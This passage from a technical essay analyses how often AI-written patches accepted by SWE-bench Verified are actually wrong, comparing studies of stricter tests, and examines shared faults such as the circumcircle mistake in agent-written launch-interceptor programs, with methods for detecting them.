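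The 29.6% is therefore not an error rate. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than a third were certainly wrong. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the easy mistake of citing the 29.6% as the share of plausible patches that are "behaviorally incorrect".

An older study of Java patches gives another measure of how often a difference is an error. It is one of 33 works on patch assessment that Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*. The study's generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of the 16 patches were incorrect and that the other six differences were false alarms.

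Human judgments of patches are not conclusive either. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers gave five judgments on each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. In Wang and colleagues' study, one author classified each patch and consulted a second when unsure, but neither was a maintainer of the projects.

### The estimate of 11%

To estimate how many of the 877 patches are wrong, Wang and colleagues assume that the 77 are typical of the 260. They then add the 23 patches that failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff's finding a difference:

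(22/77) × 260 + 23 ≈ 97 patches, or about 11% of 877.

The three tools made 1,500 attempts in total, so 97 wrong patches inflate their average score by about 6.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give 6.4 points in the text of their paper and 6.2 in the abstract, a small discrepancy compared with the other uncertainties. They put the sampling margin for 77 patches at 9.4 percentage points, so from sampling error alone, the share of wrong patches could be anywhere from about 8% to 14%.

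A slightly better estimate uses the results of the developers' tests. 45 of the 260 patches had already failed those tests, so only the other 215 need an estimate. The sample contained 66 such patches, and 11 of them were wrong. Applying the same proportion to the 215 gives about 36, and adding the 68 known failures makes 104, or 12%.

The undecided patches affect the estimates far more than this refinement does. Both estimates count them as correct, and if all of them were wrong, the first calculation would give 31% instead of 11%. The true figure is probably nearer 11%, since many undecided differences concern details that the issue's author may never have thought about, but the study has no evidence on this. The estimates also omit wrong patches for which PatchDiff found no difference, unless the developers' tests caught them.

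### Newer agents under stricter tests

The three tools in that study resolved between 53% and 62% of Verified tasks. By January 2026 the best agents resolved 79%, so their patches might have been correct more often. Two 2026 studies tested these newer patches, but they generated tests differently from PatchDiff, so their percentages and PatchDiff's can't be read as a trend.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the benchmark's own tests in two stages. GPT-5 first writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and loosens any that depend too closely on the reference patch, such as those that require its exact error message. It then adds tests for lines that the patch affects but no test has run.

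In the second stage, GPT-5 writes *mutants*, altered versions of the reference patch that should still pass the existing tests. One task was to make the astronomy library Astropy ignore capitalization when reading a certain type of file, in which "NO" marks a missing value. The reference patch accepts "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepted only "NO" and "no" still passed, because no test used "No". Three models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference patch. SWE-ABS then loosens the tests if an equivalent mutant fails, and adds a test to reject any non-equivalent mutant that passes.

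Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

They also tested many models with the same simple agent, which works only through a command line. The last column below is calculated from the models' scores.

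| Model | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS tests | Accepted patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 64.8% | 45.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 74.2% | 56.8% | 23% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (November 2025) | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning (December 2025) | 71.8% | 56.8% | 21% |

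The share of rejected patches fell only a little while the scores tripled. The newer models also solved harder tasks, where mistakes are easier to make, so they may have improved more than the last column suggests. Still, roughly a fifth of their accepted patches failed the stricter tests.

Some of those patches are plainly wrong. One task was to make the documentation tool Sphinx print a piece of Python code correctly. A patch written with Claude 4.5 Sonnet made it print A[()] as A[], which is not valid Python. Another task was to make the button that copies a record in Django's administration pages require permission to add records instead of permission to change them. One agent's patch required both permissions.

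Other rejections depend on how one reads the requirement. One Django task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI-written patches do not, and they fail a new test with an integer password. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, but their summary of the issue does not mention non-text passwords, so whether the patches are wrong depends on whether Django is supposed to accept such passwords.

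### Tests tied to the reference patch

A stricter test can require something that only the reference patch does. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this problem in 53 of them. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain binary data. The reference patch calls an existing function that displays such data safely, and limits the output to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention a limit, and the function's default is 240. But the new tests required at most 42 characters, so they would have rejected a good patch that kept the default.

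The 2,184 rejections were counted after Yu and colleagues had corrected the tests for these 53 tasks. Without those tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15.2% of the 11,041 patches. The corrected tests account for the other 501, an average of 9.5 rejections per task, compared with 3.8 for the remaining tasks. The 53 tasks may have had weaker tests to begin with, but some of the corrected tests may still be too close to the reference patch, so 1,683 is the safer figure.

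New tests were faulty in 53 of 500 tasks, which Yu and colleagues call a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is different from the share of correct patches that the tests reject. A faulty test may reject no patches or a dozen correct ones. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches by hand and sorted them by type of error. They found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, and put the rest in four smaller categories. None of the categories was for correct patches, so the results don't show how many correct patches the tests had rejected.

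Li and colleagues' system, PROBE, has a stronger safeguard. It too makes variants of the reference patch, some with 32 fixed types of change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and others with GPT-5 mini. For 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one variant passed all the original tests. PROBE made these variants to slip past the tests, so the 77% is not the share of tasks that have let through a wrong AI-written patch. Some variants may also be equivalent to the reference patch despite PROBE's filters, which would make the 77% too high.

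PROBE then writes tests that pass on the reference patch and fail on a surviving variant. It also rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. PROBE discards any test that fails on a rewritten version, since that test must depend on implementation details. A language model also screens out tests that seem specific to the implementation. Together these checks removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks.

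However, rewriting the patch cannot expose a test like the one for pytest's 42-character limit, because every rewritten version behaves exactly like the original, so it keeps the limit and passes. Only the language model's screening could catch such a test.

PROBE's tests lowered the top ten agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. They rejected 329 of about 3,850 accepted patches, or 8.5%. Many of the rejected patches fixed only the place that the issue mentioned. In one Django task, a patch changed the function that escapes text for a web page, but not a second function that has to undo the escaping before it can recognise links. The developers' tests checked only the first function.

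Li and colleagues examined 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged all of them invalid, although they also mention one ambiguous case. If that patch was correct, correct patches probably make up no more than about 7% of PROBE's rejections. This is much better evidence than SWE-ABS offers. But Li and colleagues decided nearly every case, while Wang and colleagues left two thirds of theirs undecided. PROBE's screening may have removed many of the unclear cases beforehand, or Li and colleagues may have given the reference patch more benefit of the doubt.

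Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original scores. SWE-ABS lowered their scores by 14.8 points on average and PROBE by 7.3. Either PROBE misses many wrong patches or SWE-ABS rejects many correct ones, and probably both are partly true. Judging from both studies, at least 8% of the leading agents' accepted patches were probably wrong. The 20% that SWE-ABS rejected may include many correct ones.

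Agreement between two sets of tests would help confirm their rejections, but there is little so far. Li and colleagues also ran an earlier system, UTBoost, on the ten agents' patches. It rejected 129, but only 14 of these were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. Random rejections would have overlapped on about 11. The two systems therefore seem to find largely different problems, and neither confirms the other's rejections.

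### When stricter tests do more harm than good

A test suite that rejects every patch catches all the wrong ones, so the number of rejections alone is a poor measure of a suite's quality. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure both how often tests accept wrong patches and how often they reject correct ones. Their benchmark has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, taken from newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro. Each task comes with AI-written patches, 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong in total. Coding agents write tests for each issue, and Lu and colleagues run the tests on all of its patches.

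| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is a severe standard. The tests must fail on the original code, pass on the reference patch and judge every other patch correctly, and there are about 133 of those per task. The middle columns are more useful. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tests that caught the most wrong patches, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. (The other half failed the tests or gave no usable result.)

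What this costs depends on how good the patches are. If a share *p* of the patches is correct, and the tests reject a share *w* of the wrong patches and accept a share *c* of the correct ones, then the share of rejected patches that are really wrong is

*w*(1 − *p*) / [*w*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)*p*],

counting unusable results for correct patches as rejections. Suppose that 75 of 100 patches are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would reject 22 of the 25 wrong patches, but also about 37 of the 75 correct ones. Nearly two thirds of the rejected patches would be correct, and a benchmark that used these tests would report a score of about 41% for an agent that deserved 75%. With Claude Opus 4.8's tests, the score would be about 64%. If 90 of the 100 patches were correct, more than four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejections would be mistakes. A strict test suite, like a reference that always wins, does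 more damage as the candidates improve.

These rates do not apply to SWE-ABS or PROBE, which corrected or discarded many of their tests, but they show why a study that counts only rejections is incomplete.

Lu and colleagues' labels have a weakness too, because they count a patch as "correct" if it passes the official tests. They removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too specific, but some problems remain. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its configuration listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test accepted one "wrong" patch because the test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It also rejected a "correct" patch because the test required an error for an empty list, which the official tests do not. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty list, so judged by the issue alone, accepting the first patch may not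 have been a mistake.

### Where the benchmark stands now

Studies that start from accepted patches can show only that scores are too high, because they never look at correct patches that the original tests rejected. OpenAI looked for these, and in February 2026 it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. According to Wu and colleagues, it chose 138 of the 500 tasks because models performed inconsistently on them, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found tests that required a particular implementation and others that checked for things the issue never mentioned. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

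The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks. OpenAI had picked tasks that models struggled with, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but 82 faulty tasks are at least 16% of the 500. An agent working only from the issue text could count on a score of no more than about 84%, and the best published scores were already close to that by the end of 2025. The benchmark also accepts some wrong patches, which partly offsets the correct ones it rejects in the total score, but nobody knows by how much, and the offset may not be equal for every agent.

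OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This makes a strict test even less informative, because a model that remembers the developers' fix may copy its incidental details, such as the 42-character limit, and pass a test that a model working only from the issue would fail. Agreement with a published reference patch therefore partly measures how well the model remembers that patch. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September 2026.

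The problem persists on a harder benchmark. Yu and colleagues also applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, on which the best agent had scored 45.9%. The new tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 97 of the 150 tasks, and scores on those tasks fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified. SWE-bench Pro adds explicit requirements and interfaces to the issues, which should leave fewer cases undecided, but its designers acknowledge that its tests can still reject valid solutions.

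Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluations keep uncertain verdicts separate and report how many valid patches a stricter check retains as well as how many faults it finds. They also want each study to say where its tests came from, whether the solver could see them, what behaviour they covered, who or what decided the correct output, and whether the tests ran properly. The last item can affect results. When UTBoost's developers corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, the results of 79 patches on Verified changed before any tests were added.

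## When the reference and the AI-written code share a misreading

A differentiating test exposes a faulty patch only if the patch behaves differently from the developers' fix. To find errors that an AI-written program shares with its reference, the tester needs to know their usual causes and have at least one check that does not depend on the reference.

### Three causes of the same wrong output

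Sometimes the requirement is ambiguous or incomplete, and both programs fill the gap in the same way. The research company ORA was checking student-written launch programs by formal proof, and its *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) quotes a possible example from their specification. One condition depends on how far radar points lie from "the line joining the first and last" points of a group. In geometry that line continues forever in both directions, but in ordinary English it stops at the two points. If the group starts at (0, 0) and ends at (4, 0), a point at (7, 0) is on the line in the first sense and 3 away from it in the second. Two programs that both stop the line at its end points will both return 3.

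In other cases the requirement is clear, but part of the task is so difficult that authors tend to make the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues dropped six contest problems that allowed more than one valid output, and still found many shared faults in solutions to the remaining problems, which had precise specifications. The faults were concentrated in a few models. Two of the twelve models wrote half of the 34 faulty solutions to the grid problem, and four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that timed out on another problem. The strongest models never made the mistake that caused the timeouts.

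Both programs may also use the same source, such as a library, a published algorithm or a worked example. Knight and Leveson let their students consult textbooks, and expected some might ask mathematicians, because separate companies would use the same references too. Language models share sources on a much larger scale. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorised solutions do not explain their results, since a memorised solution would be correct and the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models. This makes copying correct answers an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have learned the same unsuitable method from public code.

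The remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting an unclear sentence can help when two authors misread it the same way, but it doesn't prevent a mistake in geometry. Replacing a shared library doesn't correct the authors' misreading.

### Three points and a circle

Conditions 9 and 14 of the launch program depend on whether three selected radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points and compares its radius with the limit. Ron and colleagues found that many of the faulty agent-written versions instead computed the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points.

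The two circles are the same if the points form an acute or right-angled triangle. Their radius is then *abc*/(4*K*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are the side lengths and *K* is the area. If the triangle is obtuse, the circumcircle is larger than the smallest circle, which has the longest side as its diameter and the third point inside it.

Suppose the points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) and the limit is 3. One faulty program might find the centre of the circumcircle from the coordinates, as a Pascal version written with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, while another might use the side lengths.

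| | Faulty version using coordinates | Faulty version using side lengths | Correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Distance from the centre, (2, −3.75), to (0, 0) | √4.25 × √4.25 × 4 / (4 × 1) | Half the longest side, 4/2 |
| Radius | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2 |
| Do the points fit within a radius of 3? | No | No | Yes |

The faulty versions use different formulas and could be in different languages, but they give the same wrong answer. Comparing intermediate values wouldn't help either, because both radii are 4.25. The error grows as the points approach a straight line. With the third point at (2, 0.01), the circumcircle has a radius of about 200, while the smallest containing circle still has a radius of 2.

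Before computing the circumcircle, the Pascal version also checks that no two points are more than twice the limit apart. This adds no protection, because it cannot change the answer for any triangle. A circle that passes through two points is at least as wide as the distance between them, so whenever the check fails, the circumcircle is too large anyway.

Three random points in a square form an obtuse triangle about 73% of the time, yet sixteen of the versions appear to have failed on only 419 inputs in a million. One reason is that the error matters only when the limit lies between the two radii. Another is the error masking that Bishop described. Condition 9 holds if any eligible set of three points does not fit, and an input can contain up to 100 points. If a faulty version misjudges one set but another really is too spread out, its answer of yes is still correct. Masking may also explain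 why the faulty Rust versions failed only on conditions 9 and 14, although ORA notes that condition 2 needs the same geometric test. A tester can prevent masking by supplying inputs with only one eligible set.

### Was the specification to blame?

The fault analysis by Ron and colleagues does not support their claim that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification. They identify an ambiguity only in conditions 3 and 10, the angle conditions on which versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview differed from the reference. The experiment had one version per language from that model, and no Rust version failed on those conditions, so the ambiguity affected at most two of the model's versions. They attribute the faults in the remaining conditions mainly to ordinary implementation errors, such as a wrong formula or a missing check on whether a condition applies.

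The circle conditions are unambiguous. ORA formally states that three points fit within radius *r* if some point is no further than *r* from any of them, so the circle does not have to pass through the points. The faulty function in the Pascal version is named CircleContainsThreePoints, which matches the requirement, but the formula inside it is wrong. This is therefore more a mistake in geometry than a misreading.

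People have made the same mistake too. ORA found a function that always used the circumcircle, even for obtuse triangles, in code that students at Syracuse University wrote for the same specification. A common source may still have contributed, because the formula for the circle through three points is in many geometry textbooks and may be the first one that a student or a model finds. Ron and colleagues have published all their versions, so someone could check whether the faulty ones also share odd steps or names, which would suggest a common source.

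The case for Ron and colleagues' claim is slightly stronger than their analysis shows. In condition 7, some versions measured the distance to a segment instead of an infinite line. Ron and colleagues count this as an implementation error, although the specification's wording arguably permits it. But this fault is minor compared with the circle mistake, which a clearer specification would have prevented only by warning programmers about the geometry.

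### What earlier fault analyses found

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures of each version in the 1986 experiment to the faults responsible. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which indicated that some parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, apparently different errors made programs fail on the same inputs, because special cases caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to prevent either kind of shared failure.

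A tester is better placed when the errors are different, because the wrong outputs may then differ too.

It is sometimes debatable whether a shared failure is a fault. Some of the 1986 programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which Knight and Leveson counted as an error. Near π radians (a straight line), the cosine hardly changes with the angle. Angles of 3.1416 and 3.1406 have cosines of about −1 and −0.9999995, so with a tolerance of one part in a million, the cosines count as equal but the angles do not. ORA replied that comparing angles is not obviously more accurate, because a program must usually calculate the cosine first to find the angle.

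ORA objected more broadly that if the gold program uses one sound method and several versions use another, rounding differences will make those versions appear to fail together. It suggested running the gold program several times, slightly and randomly altering the numbers in each comparison, and counting a version as wrong only if its output matches none of those runs. Under this rule, many disagreements at the edge of a tolerance would not count as failures, but a radius of 4.25 where the correct one is 2 still would, so the circle fault is real even by ORA's standard.

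Bishop reports that in other early experiments, many of the faults were similar across versions and the specification was the major cause. In the German reactor experiment, two of the three versions had the same fault in ten cases. Knight and Leveson's specification had been carefully revised, so the shared errors in their experiment probably came mostly from the difficult geometry. People rarely revise everyday instructions to a coding agent that carefully. Wang and colleagues could not use the issue text to settle two thirds of the patch differences they examined, so unclear requirements may well be a more common cause of shared errors in ordinary work than they were in the launch program.

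Bishop found that relatively formal notations reduced the number of specification faults. Questions from programmers also help, because each one can reveal a gap before anyone writes code that depends on it. In a NASA experiment, the teams asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in a later project. Someone who asks an agent to write a reference implementation could first have the agent list every point the requirement leaves open, then send that list to the requirement's author.

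Writing the specification twice can also expose faults in it. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which researchers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent before programming began. In another project, one person wrote the specifications in three different languages, so their independence was "syntactic only". Asking a model to reword a prompt has the same weakness, because the new wording will usually keep the original interpretation.

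Bishop also reports, for four experiments, the largest number of versions that shared one fault. The last row adds the sixteen agent-written versions that appear to share the circle mistake.

| Experiment | Versions | Most versions with the same fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 4 | 15% |
| NASA sensor program | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| UCLA flight control | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| UI/Rockwell flight control | 12 | 2 | 17% |
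| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The UCLA figure means little, because any shared fault must appear in at least two versions. Among the larger experiments, the one with coding agents had the highest share of versions with the same mistake. That share was about twice the share affected by the most common fault in the 1986 experiment, which used the same task.

### Expected values from the requirement's author

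The person who wrote the requirement can work out some correct outputs by hand before seeing what either program returns. For the three points above, a sketch shows that a circle centred halfway between the outer two contains the third, so the smallest radius is 2. The best limits to test are just above and just below this value, such as 2.01 and 1.99. The faulty versions wrongly return no at 2.01. They would pass with a limit of 1 or 5, because the correct radius and the faulty one are both on the same side of each limit.

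The choice of examples matters more than their number. If the fifteen examples the agents received were random, a version that fails on 419 inputs in a million would have a 99.4% chance of passing them all. Six sketches would do better: an acute triangle, a right-angled triangle, an obtuse triangle, three points in a line, two points in the same place, and all three in the same place. Testing the obtuse triangle with limits just above and below the correct radius would expose the mistake every time.

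The person who works out the expected values can make mistakes too, and programmers will then fit their code to a wrong answer, as happened with the incorrect acceptance test in the PODS reactor project. It is worth having a second person work out the most important values. A model that calculates them from the candidate's prompt may repeat the candidate's error, and it certainly will if it takes them from the candidate's output.

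### Properties of a correct answer

Some properties hold for every correct output, so the tester can check them without knowing the answer. For example, if three points fit in the circle, no two of them can be more than twice the limit apart. But the faulty versions also satisfy this property, so checking it would miss the error.

ORA's definition gives a better property. If any point lies within the limit of all three radar points, the answer must be yes. In the example, the limit is 3, and (2, 0) is 2 away from each of the two outer points and 0.5 away from the third, so an answer of no is wrong.

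To catch every wrong answer that the circle mistake produces for a single set of points, the tester only has to try the midpoints of the three sides as centres. The circumcircle is never smaller than the smallest containing circle, so a faulty version can be wrong only when it answers "no", and only for an obtuse triangle. In that case, the midpoint of the longest side is the centre of the correct circle.

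A tester who doesn't know this could try random centres instead. In the example, about half the points in the smallest upright rectangle around the triangle are within 3 of all three radar points, so ten random attempts would all miss only about once in a thousand times. Finding a suitable centre proves that the points fit, but a failed search is inconclusive because it may have missed one.

Proof can expose a misreading that the reference and the AI-written code share. ORA recommends giving each geometric function two definitions, one that states the meaning clearly and one that a program can calculate, and proving that they agree. For the circumcircle formula, the proof would fail for obtuse triangles. ORA found the Syracuse students' circle error during its verification work, along with a routine that read variables before they had been set. The work took considerable effort, and ORA had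 to rewrite most of the geometric functions.

### Related inputs

A tester may not know the correct output but still know how a change in the input should affect it. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study of the launch programs that uses this idea. Its method, *data diversity*, runs one program on several equivalent forms of the same input, such as radar points shifted to a new origin or rotated about a point. The method was meant to keep a faulty system working, but it also suits testing because different answers to equivalent inputs indicate an error.

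The relation has to be one that the mistake breaks, and the mistake doesn't break most of the obvious relations for circles. The table starts from the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 2) with a limit of 3. These points form a right-angled triangle, so both methods give a radius of 2 and correctly answer that the points fit.

| Change | Correct answer | Answer from the circumcircle |
|---|---|---|
| Shift all three points by the same amount | Fits | Fits |
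| Rotate all three points together | Fits | Fits |
| Double every coordinate and the limit | Fits | Fits |
| Raise the limit to 5 | Fits | Fits |
| Move the third point to (2, 0.5), inside the original triangle | Fits | Does not fit |

The last relation works because moving a point into the triangle cannot make the points harder to contain. The tester has to understand what containment means to think of it. The other relations also hold for circumcircles, so a program that wrongly computes the circumcircle would pass them on any number of inputs.

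Knight's report also describes a pilot experiment with small random changes to the input. The researchers moved each radar point by 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, on a scale where coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and measured how often the program still failed. Larger movements were more likely to avoid the failure, but the results varied widely from fault to fault. If each changed copy of the input fails with probability *q*, all *n* copies fail with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>.

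The report's maps of two faults help explain the variation. In each case the failing inputs formed a solid region with no correct outputs inside it, at least at the resolution the researchers used, and one region was tens of billions of times larger than the other. The circle mistake also produces a solid region. If the outer points stay at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the limit is 3, the faulty versions are wrong whenever the third point is at (2, *h*) with *h* between 0 and about 0.76. Moving all three points of the original example by 0.1 leaves the input in the failing region, so *q* is 1 and every copy gives the same wrong answer.

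### Inputs on which two readings differ

If the tester can think of two ways to read the requirement, the most direct check is an input for which they give different outputs. To find one, the tester writes each reading as a short function and searches for an input where the two differ, just as when comparing two programs. For the circle, any obtuse triangle works if the limit is between the two radii. Every such input exposes the mistake unless another set of points masks it, while 419 in a million random inputs expose it.

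The requirement's author then only has to say whether these three points should fit within a radius of 3. The same approach works for unclear wording. The tester can ask whether the point (7, 0) is at distance 0 or 3 from the line through (0, 0) and (4, 0), or whether a payment on 30 April should be followed by one on 30 May or 31 May. An author can usually answer questions like these at once, even one who would skim past an abstract list of ambiguities.

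It is hard to think of the second reading. Extra AI-written versions can help, even though their majority vote is unreliable. If sixteen of the 48 launch versions share the circle mistake, two versions drawn at random both have it about 11% of the time, but five all have it only about 0.3% of the time. At least one of the five will therefore usually disagree with the others if the tester runs enough inputs. Samples from a single model would be more alike than these versions. The tester should take any disagreement to the requirement's author, even if four versions agree and only one differs.

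### When the requirement itself is wrong

A clear requirement can still produce unwanted results. ORA found such a case in condition 7, where a group of radar points may end almost exactly where it began. Suppose a group starts at (0, 0) and includes the point (3, 4). If the group also ends at (0, 0), the specification uses the distance between (0, 0) and (3, 4), which is 5. If it ends at (0.000001, 0), the line through its start and end is horizontal, and the distance from (3, 4) to that line is 4. If it ends at (0, 0.000001), the line is vertical and the distance is 3.

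Two programs that follow the text will agree on all three distances, and expected values worked out from the text will match them. But no real radar could tell these three end points apart, so the decision to launch might depend on noise. Bishop warns that heavy reliance on separately written programs can lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification". Where possible, he prefers to add protection that works in a different way, as nuclear plants do with both shutdown rods and boronated water.
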